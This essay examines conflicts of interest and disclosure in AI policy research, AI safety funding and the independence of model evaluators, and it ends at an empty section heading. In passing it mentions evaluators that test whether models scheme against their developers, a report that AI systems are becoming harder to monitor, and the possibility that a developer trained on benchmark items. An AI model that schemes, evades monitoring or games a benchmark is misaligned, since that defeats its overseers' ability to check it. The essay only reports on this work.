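Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how well people cope with that task. They recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and randomly made each one either an adviser or an estimator. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06, after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The advisers could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down suggested values, which the experimenters shuffled and handed out to the estimators.

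Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the payment scheme. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value. The payment fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, reaching zero once the error passed $5. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the estimators to be right, and the estimators knew this.

The other advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, from $1 for a small overestimate to $5.50 for one of more than $5. For about half of these advisers, the estimator saw a note in large bold type under the suggestion saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimate was. The estimators paired with the rest didn't know about the incentive.

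All the advisers also recorded their own best guess in private and could earn up to $2 for accuracy, so the researchers could measure how much each adviser exaggerated.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
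| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators became more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their guesses widened by about $2.50, but this wasn't enough to offset the $4 rise in the advice. They had also seen the jar only briefly, so they had little else to go on. Estimators' earnings fell by about a fifth and advisers' rose by about a quarter. The increase in estimators' errors was clearly statistically significant, while the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold.

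The average guess with disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, even though individual guesses were further off. Students generally underestimated the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the true value by accident. This also explains why estimators with a secretly conflicted adviser did about as well as those with an unconflicted one. To correct for this, the researchers recalculated the errors using the unconflicted advisers' average estimate of each jar as its value. The average error was then $3.41 with no conflict, $4.52 with a hidden conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one, so disclosure still made the guesses less accurate.

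Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The estimators' failure probably has a lot to do with anchoring, in which people's guesses shift towards a number they have seen, even when they know they should ignore it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. They first suggested an answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. These warnings had no significant effect on how far the suggestions shifted the students' answers.

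The coin-jar task was hard and its advisers were anonymous strangers, so Cain ran a larger version with 261 people and four real houses in Pittsburgh. Each estimator had detailed information about the houses and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested an average price of $236,137, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested $255,394, compared with about $204,000 from advisers with no conflict. The exaggeration therefore wasn't limited to the coin-jar task, although this time the estimators discounted the advice significantly.

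In a passage from the 2005 article, reproduced in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, the researchers called the experiment "admittedly stylized" and said they did not believe that disclosure always hurts the people who receive advice.

### When disclosure helps

Disclosure seems to work best when people can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014) describes three experiments in which advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to turn it down, so that they had nothing embarrassing to report. The advisers in the coin-jar experiment couldn't refuse their conflict, but a policy researcher usually can, by declining a consulting contract.

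Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. Readers of a paper on AI policy can often make this comparison by looking up what someone without a stake has written.

Other studies are less encouraging. *The Burden of Disclosure*, by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, reports six experiments in which disclosure could lower people's trust in advice yet increase the pressure they felt to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. This pressure dropped when people could decide in private, so it is a much more serious problem for a patient sitting opposite a doctor than for someone reading a report at home. Deck and Tracy, who studied advisers with reputations to protect in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, still warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and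 may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, distrust the more positive laboratory results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments where the adviser is deliberately lying and this is unrealistically obvious. Most real bias is subtler and often unconscious, so a disclosure doesn't tell the reader how much bias to correct for.

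This research is a good argument against relying on disclosure alone, but it gives little support for secrecy because it mostly measures how disclosure affects the person receiving the advice. Disclosure in a published paper also reaches editors, journalists and officials, who can seek a second opinion or insist on a stricter remedy.

### What sponsorship does in medicine

The best evidence that conflicts of interest are associated with different research results comes from medicine. Lundh and colleagues' *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review, combined studies that compared drug and device research with and without company sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

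Part of the gap could be innocent, since companies may sponsor trials of products they already have good reason to believe in. The sponsored studies did not look worse on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so any bias behind the gap probably comes from choices those measures don't capture, such as which rival drug to compare against and at what dose. Even a careful reader could miss those choices, so it helps to know who paid for the study.

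Nobody has comparable evidence for AI policy research. The same mechanism could easily apply, because an author who chooses which risks to study and which costs to count has at least as much freedom as one who designs a drug trial. But the size of the effect in AI is unknown, and we can't assume the 27% figure holds there.

### Missing affiliations in AI policy writing

In 2024, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that highly committal policies should require a high standard of evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) pointed out that the article listed only university affiliations for five of the seventeen and didn't disclose their ties to companies. The five included a vice president of AI research at Meta and co-founders of World Labs, Together.ai, Databricks, Anyscale and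 :probabl.

In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the article reflected their personal views. The note didn't identify those authors or the companies, so readers learned that a conflict existed but couldn't judge it.

Casper and colleagues describe the ties as "conveniently hidden", which is a bit unfair. Anyone could have found these jobs with a quick search, and many of the same researchers listed their company roles when they published a follow-up in 2025. The complaint is still right in substance. A busy legislative aide won't search for seventeen people, and readers will judge a call to wait for more evidence differently if some of its authors run companies that regulation could affect. The ties don't show that the argument was wrong, however. According to the same count, twelve of the authors had no such ties and signed the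 same text.

### The philosophers' letter

Philosophy journals have had even weaker norms. In summer 2026 O'Connor and Callender, who both study how industries influence science, circulated an open letter asking the journals to make authors disclose relevant industry ties. The letter, excerpted in Leiter Reports (2026), singled out ties with companies that make AI products, and about 170 people had signed it by early July. O'Connor had told *Science* that connections between industry and philosophy had grown a great deal in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

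Kumar, who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, accepts the case for disclosure in philosophy, although the need for it is not obvious. Unlike a drug trial, which rests on work that readers can't see, a philosophical argument is all on the page, and who paid for it doesn't affect whether it is sound. But authors choose which questions to raise and how much space to give each objection, and readers can't see what they left out. A company could also tilt the whole literature, without anyone writing dishonestly, by funding only philosophers who already agree with it.

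Kumar objects to the letter's scope. It also covers close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies, calls for retroactive disclosures, and would allow retraction for failures to disclose, where he thinks correction may be enough. Disclosure of relationships should probably be limited to the household. A spouse's salary and shares are, for most purposes, the author's money too, but a rule that covers friends would force people to publish details of other people's lives. One commenter on O'Connor and Callender's post suggested that journals could keep information about personal relationships on file and provide it on request.

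The longest argument in the comments was about travel. Lin thought it would be impossible to work out who had sponsored all his conference trips over 20 years, and noted that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel in its policy. Callender replied that paid trips were among the most famous perks drug companies gave to doctors. He said he would be suspicious if AI ethics conferences were lavish, took place in Hawaii, and admitted only people who had never advocated regulation. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, proposed that each author keep a public register of interests and link to it from papers. This is a good solution, because authors would record each trip only once, and readers could see how someone's ties had changed over time.

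Kumar's broader worry is that disclosures could become a list of people to shun. If philosophers regard AI companies as comparable to tobacco companies, he argues, they won't be satisfied with a line at the end of an article. Callender said that he and O'Connor were asking only for transparency, though he personally supports cutting ties in special cases such as tobacco. The risk is real and would be a reason to oppose a blacklist if anyone proposed one, but readers still need the information.

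The two also disagree about how much industry money matters. Kumar thinks a few funded enthusiasts can hardly skew a literature that is overwhelmingly critical of AI, and that foundations with political aims, such as Mellon, distort the humanities more. Callender answered that a handful of scientists had a massive effect on climate change denial. Both points support a rule that covers every outside funder, and Kumar says the letter's position is that disclosure should be standard for all externally funded research. Kumar ended his essay by disclosing that a grant from the PPE Research Consortium and the John Templeton Foundation supported it.

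### Statements that give enough detail

Some recent papers disclose conflicts much better. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out an agenda for protecting AI systems. Its authors come from the research institute RAND, the security company Irregular and several other organisations. The paper discloses that Irregular sells testing and auditing services to AI developers, and that two authors co-founded the company and own equity in it. It lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including standards for adversarial testing and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also discloses that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper's rankings.

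The paper ranks specifications for adversarial testing as the second most cost-effective priority in the field, and auditing protocols as the seventh most important. Given this disclosure, those two rankings deserve more scrutiny than, say, the one for tamper-resistant hardware. RAND also required peer reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome, gave them the disclosure in advance, and asked them to check whether the method favoured the conflicted authors.

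The statement omits the value of the equity and how the agenda might benefit Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that employs another author. Gekker and colleagues may also be too optimistic about reviewers. They cite research suggesting that reviewers who know about a conflict examine a paper more closely, but in a randomised trial covering 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal, John and colleagues (2019) found that showing reviewers the authors' disclosures did not significantly affect their ratings. RAND's specific instructions to reviewers may work better than just attaching a form.

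A disclosure can be much shorter when less is at stake. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) states that Marks works for the bank NatWest but did the research in a personal capacity, and that the bank had no role in the study or the decision to publish. That is probably enough, because NatWest has little obvious interest in how language models rate the feeling of winning £10.

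### One author, two disclosures

Imagine a researcher who argues that governments should accept AI developers' own safety tests instead of requiring outside audits. She owns shares in one developer, her husband works for another, and her grant comes from a foundation that holds AI shares. She might write:

> The author has worked in the technology industry and receives philanthropic support. The views expressed are her own.

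Every word of the disclosure is true, but a reader can't tell whether she still has a stake in any company, whether that stake is worth $500 or $5 million, or whether the company has anything to do with audits. The disclosure omits her husband's job, and "philanthropic support" sounds like evidence of independence. Saying that her views are her own doesn't help, since the same is true of a biased author.

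An adequate version takes a few more lines:

> I worked at Company A, a frontier developer, until 2024 and own shares in it worth about $400,000, more than twice my annual salary. My husband works for Company B, another frontier developer, which pays him partly in shares. Foundation C funded this paper with a $150,000 grant and holds about a fifth of its endowment in Company A. The foundation's staff commented on a draft but could not change or block it. Compulsory audits, which I argue against, would cost both companies money. A colleague with no stake in either company and no funding from the foundation chose the case studies.

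Now the reader can see that all three interests favour the paper's conclusion, and that the shares are large enough to matter to the author. The foundation's influence looks weaker because its staff couldn't block the paper, though she may still hope for another grant. The reader can also tell that the case studies are fairly safe to rely on, but that her estimate of audit costs is worth checking against a source with no stake in the answer.

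Even the better disclosure doesn't show whether she is wrong, or how much to discount what she says. It can also be unclear which position would serve her interests. If she had recommended strict audits, she might seem to be arguing against her own interests, but a costly rule can help a rich developer by driving out smaller competitors.

Disclosure of this quality is probably enough for a paper that others can check and answer. It wouldn't be enough if the government asked her to join a panel that decides whether to require audits. She could sell her shares and finish with the foundation's grant before joining, but her husband's job would still be a conflict, so she should stay out of the vote.

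## Funders of AI safety work and what they disclose

Readers can learn from a disclosure who paid for a paper, but not which papers went unwritten because no funder was interested. In AI safety, a handful of donors make most of these funding decisions, and neither voters nor customers can remove them.

Reliance on a single large funder affects small groups most. In May 2026 the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety start-up, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter critical of the industry. That funder, Coefficient Giving, had turned down his request for $1 million. Larger groups depend on it too. Redwood Research reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, and kept going on its savings. These figures may exaggerate the fall in its funding, since American non-profits often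 record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient and that OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Without Coefficient's funding, Redwood might not have been available for that investigation.

### Why donors might owe the public an explanation

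Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues in his book *Just Giving* (2018) that large gifts are a form of power because they shape what researchers study and which policies receive attention. A company that makes bad products loses customers and a bad government can lose an election, but a foundation that makes bad grants faces no similar check, and its grantees have good reason not to complain. The public also subsidises the giving. An American in the top tax bracket who gives away $1 million can save roughly $350,000 in federal income tax. Reich concludes that big donors should justify to the public what they do with their money, and that the public should scrutinise them as well as thank them.

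The subsidy is the least important part of the argument, since a donor who claimed no tax relief would have just as much influence.

Americans once worried more about whether foundations were accountable to the public. When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation in the early 1910s, his advisers offered to cap its assets and to let a panel that included the US president veto its trustees. Congress still didn't pass the bill, and New York State chartered the foundation in 1913 without those conditions.

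The main reply is that private money protects dissent. If governments paid for all research, unpopular questions would get little attention, and donors who had to win public approval for each grant would avoid them too. Reich accepts much of this, and thinks foundations are at their best when they fund long-term experiments that neither politicians nor companies would risk. AI safety is a good example. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026), Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) was funding it before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

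But the reply supports a donor's freedom to choose, while Reich is asking donors to explain their choices. The reply also works only if there are many donors who want different things, so that a group rejected by one can try another. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40% of the tracked total. In October 2025, Coefficient published a post asking for more funders to correct its blind spots. More funders are coming, but most of their money comes from AI companies.

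### Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures

Coefficient's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Good Ventures has no staff, so Coefficient investigates and recommends its grants. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which draws on the foundation's tax returns, shows that it paid out $377 million in the year to June 2024 and ended the year with $7.94 billion in assets. Those totals cover every cause the foundation supports, including malaria and farm animal welfare.

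Coefficient lists the grants in a public database, and they also appear on Good Ventures Foundation's tax return. The foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 shows $17.9 million for a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and about $9.2 million for the Center for AI Safety. The return describes each grant's purpose in a few words, often just "general support".

Coefficient has explained its general views on AI much more thoroughly than most funders would. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes the team he led there, which published long reports on when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be. The reports were meant to let a thoughtful person who didn't trust the staff follow their reasoning and point out errors. This is close to what Reich wants. However, the reports explain why Coefficient funds AI safety at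 all, while a rejected applicant needs to know why it funded someone else.

Coefficient doesn't name the applicants it rejects, and neither do the other funders in this section. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal isn't much evidence of that, since a funder could easily think that protests don't work, but outsiders can't check. Naming rejected applicants would embarrass them and might scare off other donors, so it would be better for funders to publish how many proposals of each type they received, how many they funded, and their usual reasons for refusal.

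Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates grants to keep a list of relatives, partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and financial interests that overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, which can be disclosure to the people who approve the grant, review by an independent reviewer, or recusal. Staff can't trade shares in companies on a restricted list and must declare gifts worth over $50 that they can't politely refuse.

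All this disclosure is internal. The public sees a summary of the rules but not which grants led to a recusal. The summary covers only "team members" and doesn't mention investments held by the donors whose money Coefficient directs.

### How much of the money depends on AI

Good Ventures' tax return lists its shares by name, and a lot of them are in companies that gain from AI. At the end of June 2023 the largest such holdings were:

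| Company | Value of shares |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $281 million |
| Nvidia | $278 million |
| TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips | $226 million |
| Alphabet | $193 million |
| ASML, which makes chip-making machines | $135 million |
| Amazon | $68 million |

These six holdings make up nearly half of the foundation's directly held shares and a fifth of its total assets. The foundation held about 41 times as much Microsoft stock as Apple stock when Apple was the more valuable company, which suggests its investments were a bet on AI and didn't just follow the market.

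There is a reasonable case for holding these shares, which investors call mission hedging. If AI advances faster than expected, the risks arrive sooner and the shares rise, so the foundation has more to give just when safety work needs it. Moskovitz and Tuna also can't take the money for themselves, which makes the conflict of interest milder than if they held the shares personally. A conflict remains because a law that slowed AI down would still reduce the foundation's assets.

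Anthropic matters more than any of these companies because so many of Coefficient's grantees study or criticise it. Anthropic named Moskovitz as an investor when it announced its first large funding round in May 2021. The 2023 tax return lists no Anthropic shares, but it reports $173 million in venture capital and $847 million in private equity only as totals, which could include an indirect stake. Moskovitz could also have kept the shares himself, put them into a company, or given them to another charity.

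The 2023 return therefore doesn't show whether Good Ventures owned any of Anthropic. Anthropic's listing helps only a little, because at a $1.5 trillion valuation a stake worth tens of billions of dollars could stay below the 5% threshold for naming shareholders. The couple could settle the matter by publishing, each year, the total value of what they and their foundations hold in frontier developers.

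### People who moved from the funder to Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025. He led the revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that came out in February 2026.

Open Philanthropy disclosed some of these ties early on, and more frankly than most funders do. On its web page about a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it said that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy. One of the two was her brother Dario, now Anthropic's chief executive.

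*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic has affected Coefficient's grants, but adds that no mechanism exists to prevent this. The second claim is too strong because Coefficient's policy would require a grant investigator who is a close friend of Karnofsky's, or whom he mentored, to disclose the relationship internally and possibly step aside. A fairer criticism is that the public can't see whether this has ever happened.

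Carlsmith followed in November 2025 to work on the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave. His team did research, so his move is weaker evidence of a problem than a grantmaker's would be. Still, two prominent people have now made the same move. Coefficient's staff may reasonably see Anthropic as a possible next employer, and that career interest is harder to list in a disclosure than a spouse or shares.

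### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and observes its board meetings, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. He is also the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has given out $150 million since 2019.

In the fund's unusual selection process, several recommenders each get an imaginary budget and estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant. A program allocates the budgets based on these estimates, and Tallinn and other donors use the results to decide what to fund. One enthusiastic recommender can therefore get money for a group that the others dislike, which makes influence over grants slightly less concentrated. The fund publishes the recipients and amounts from each round. It doesn't generally explain individual decisions, although Zvi Mowshowitz,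 who has served as a recommender, has written at length about how he judged applicants.

Tallinn's holdings are much harder to trace. He is an individual, not a foundation, so no public tax return lists his investments, and the public doesn't know how much of his giving depends on Anthropic's share price.

### The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund

The OpenAI Foundation depends financially on AI. Its 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion at the company's June 2026 valuation, and the Foundation has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* predicts that the Foundation and Coefficient will be the two main channels for new AI wealth. Because the Foundation's board overlaps so heavily with OpenAI's, a safety group seeking a grant to investigate OpenAI would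 mostly be asking people who have a duty to the company. The Foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by letting the two directors who aren't on OpenAI's board decide such grants, and by publishing which directors recused themselves.

Anthropic is setting up something similar with fewer disclosure duties. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), its Public Benefit Fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a set baseline. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion, which would make the first 5% worth $75 billion. If that value were the baseline and rose by 50%, the fund could hold 7% of a $2.25 trillion company, or about $158 billion, more than double its starting value. Anyone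 hoping for a grant would therefore have a strong interest in the company doing well.

Anthropic chose to make the fund a limited liability company that it owns outright, so that it can switch between different forms of giving, such as large donations to non-profits and direct payments to groups of people. As a result, the fund won't have to list its grants as a private foundation would. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would get the money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. That promise is valuable, but the fund could still pay a think tank to write about AI policy, and Anthropic can lobby with its other money. The company could remove most of the doubt, and give up very little,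 by publishing each grant within a month or so.

### Anthropic's founders and staff as donors

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth roughly $120 billion at the November valuation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic counts about 20% of its shares as committed to public benefit, including the founders' pledge, staff pledges and the new fund. Those shares would be worth about $300 billion, nearly 40 times what Good Ventures had in 2024.

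The founders haven't named recipients, and some of the money will go to causes unrelated to AI, such as malaria nets. But Transformer found good reasons to expect a lot of it to reach AI safety groups. Many employees belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out which donations do the most good and has long prioritised AI. Karnofsky has written that employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profits that might review Anthropic's safety claims.

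Employees don't have to disclose these gifts, whether they give directly or through a donor-advised fund. The prospectus shows roughly what the founders own, but ordinary employees' holdings are not public.

Thousands of Anthropic employees may favour the same sort of group when they donate, because they share an employer and have similar friends. This is a more likely problem than one employee giving $5 million to get a favourable report. Research that helps companies make their models safer would benefit, but campaigns to stop Anthropic from training models probably wouldn't. Some employees have serious doubts about the company, so their donations could follow a different pattern. Outsiders could check only if recipients published their donors' employers.

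| Funder | Grants | Reasons | Holdings in AI companies | Recusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient and Good Ventures | Database and tax return | Long research on AI, brief notes on grants | Listed shares by name, private funds as totals, donors' own holdings private | Policy public, individual cases private |
| Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund | Recipients and sums for each round | Little, apart from recommenders who choose to write | Tallinn's role as an investor is public, the size of his stake isn't | Individual cases private |
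| OpenAI Foundation | Announcements and annual return | Broad aims | 26% of OpenAI | Individual cases private |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | None announced by 21 October 2026 | Broad aims | 5% of Anthropic, if stockholders approve | Overseers not named by 21 October 2026 |
| Anthropic's founders and staff | Only what they choose to publish | Only what they choose to publish | Founders' shares public, most staff's private | No common rule |

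### What the recipients promise

A group that takes money can set its own limits, whatever its funders publish. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, published a policy on funding and conflicts of interest while a larger charity, Effective Ventures, still sponsored it. GovAI named its main funders and accepted no money from for-profit organisations. People with a moderate or strong conflict of interest could not take part in a decision, and those with a strong conflict could not offer opinions on it either. GovAI needed this rule because Allan Dafoe, who chaired its advisory board, had a senior job at DeepMind.

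The ban on company money leaves a large gap, however. Three of the five main institutional funders GovAI listed had links to Anthropic's 2021 funding round. Open Philanthropy, which had provided most of GovAI's money, was funded by Moskovitz. Tallinn backed the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Center for Emerging Risk Research had itself invested in Anthropic. These links don't show that GovAI went easy on Anthropic, but a reader who saw only "no donations from for-profit organisations" would overestimate how separate the two were.

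Other groups have different rules on industry funding. METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it is usually stricter in practice. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses donations from any employee of a frontier developer. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI companies. The next section covers whether such funding compromises evaluators.

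In March 2026, Transformer found that the Center for AI Safety and the research groups FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from frontier developers' staff, though they may have private rules. The Center for AI Safety drafts and promotes legislation as well as doing research, so it should be one of the first to publish a policy. In 2024, critics pointed out that its director, Dan Hendrycks, owned part of an AI safety company that might benefit from SB 1047, a bill the center sponsored. He then said he would give up the stake. A published rule would have dealt with the conflict before it drew criticism.

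A group can also limit how much it takes from any one donor. GiveWell (2017), a charity evaluator that helped create Open Philanthropy, caps support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. If they withdrew, GiveWell would have to make cuts but would survive. The Center for AI Safety got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. A 20% cap would be unrealistic for most AI safety groups today because they have too few other donors, but they could all publish the percentage of their funding that comes from their largest donor.

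### Paying for policy staff

The argument over funders' influence reached Congress in October 2023, when Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Grantexec's *Good Ventures Foundation* reports that Good Ventures had given Horizon $11.84 million in the tax year that had just ended, slightly more than it gave the research institute RAND. Good Ventures' tax return also lists small grants for fellowships at think tanks, such as $92,000 for AI experts at the Brookings Institution.

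Critics said that a billionaire with ties to AI companies was supplying the people who advised lawmakers on AI. They feared that these fellows would focus Congress on speculative catastrophes rather than present harms such as discrimination, and steer it towards licensing rules that the leading companies could afford but smaller rivals couldn't. Horizon replied that it took no positions on policy, that the offices chose their own fellows, and that Congress badly needed technical knowledge it couldn't pay for. Outside groups had funded scientists in Congress for decades. In December, Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to pay for AI fellows through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

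Horizon's answer addresses the charge that the funder gave fellows instructions, but people could be worried without believing that charge. A senator who picks from a list of candidates still depends on whoever paid to draw it up. The same rule should apply to Google's money and Moskovitz's, so the critics' remedy can't be to ban outside funding only from people worried about catastrophe. Each office could publish who pays its fellows and what they work on, and keep them away from decisions that directly affect their funders.

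Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic is spending $150 million on a more recent programme, Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 people trained to use Claude in non-profits for a year. Anthropic's interest is easier to see here, since its name is on the programme and the fellows teach people to use its product. The arrangement could still become awkward if a host organisation also comments on AI policy, so hosts should disclose the fellow's placement when commenting.

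### Paying for journalism

Transformer, which reported on the donations Anthropic's staff are likely to make, has a stake in the subject too, because Coefficient is its primary funder. The article disclosed this in the sentence that first linked Coefficient to Karnofsky. It also disclosed that a person it quoted had donated to Transformer's publisher, Tarbell. Longview Philanthropy, a donor adviser that the article named as a likely beneficiary of the new money, had donated to Tarbell as well, but Transformer disclosed this only in a later update.

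The article included Elmore's accusation against Coefficient and a warning about groupthink among safety groups, so Coefficient's funding didn't keep criticism of Coefficient out of it. But one article isn't enough to tell whether funding affects which stories a newsroom assigns. Tarbell also pays for reporters at other news outlets, whose readers are less likely to know where the money comes from. Those outlets should name the funder in the story itself, as Transformer does.

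## How independent outside evaluators are

Funding is only part of what makes an evaluator independent. Transformer can criticise Anthropic without its help, but an evaluator usually can't test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it. Even an evaluator whose donors create no conflict of interest therefore depends on the company it judges.

### Five parts of independence

An evaluator is independent if it is free from the control, money and goodwill of the party it judges. Five questions help to check this:

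1. Who pays the evaluator?
2. Who grants access to models, documents and staff, and can they withdraw it?
3. Who may edit or block what the evaluator publishes?
4. Where do its staff come from, and where do they go next?
5. Who chose the evaluator?

METR's funding is fairly independent of AI developers. METR says it relies mainly on donations and takes no money from developers or their current staff. Developers do give it a lot of free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. Its staff have closer ties to the industry. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, came from Open Philanthropy.

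Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release and publishes findings that developers may not like. In December 2026, for example, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. But governments also want things from AI companies. In July 2025 British ministers signed an agreement with OpenAI that included exploring investment in data centres.

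Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, accepts payment from companies. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated and that the field should model itself on larger, established industries. In most of those industries, the company being examined pays. Apollo also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so it could test a developer that is also a customer for its software.

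| | METR | UK AI Security Institute | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Strong: donors, no company money, but free tokens | Strong: taxpayers | Weak: developers can be clients |
| Who grants access | Weak: the developer | Weak: the developer, by voluntary agreement | Weak: the developer |
| Who controls publication | Partial: varies by project, from a company veto to limited redactions | Partial: the government decides, and holds back sensitive details | Partial: has publishing norms, but results often appear in the developer's own system card |
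| Where staff come from and go | Partial: close ties to developers, with a conflict policy | Partial: hires from developers, but civil service rules can restrict later jobs | Partial: has a conflict policy |
| Who chose it | Weak: the developer | Partial: ministers set its remit, developers agree to tests | Weak: the developer |

Access is the weak point for all three. A developer can punish an evaluator without cancelling an agreement, by providing less data next time or inviting someone else. It can also discourage its own staff from talking. OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak may have had that effect, whatever the real reason for it.

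### FrontierMath

The clearest case of a funding problem in AI evaluation is FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished maths problems that Epoch AI launched in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch then updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

OpenAI commissioned the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and could see most of the questions and solutions. Its contract barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement, so some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying. OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors about the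 partnership.

No evidence has emerged that OpenAI cheated, but outsiders couldn't rule it out. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, though this was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested, probably with less computing power, and Epoch had changed the problem set. OpenAI's result may have been sound, but the secrecy made it look suspicious.

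Epoch published the terms of its deal with OpenAI and promised to disclose sponsorship and data access from the start, and to tell contributors about both before they begin work. It also withheld from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems, so that it could compare a model's scores on those problems with its scores on the rest. This check is more useful than the disclosure because it makes cheating detectable. Epoch still takes money from companies, which seems acceptable for a benchmark if the sponsor can't see all the answers.

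### The case against METR

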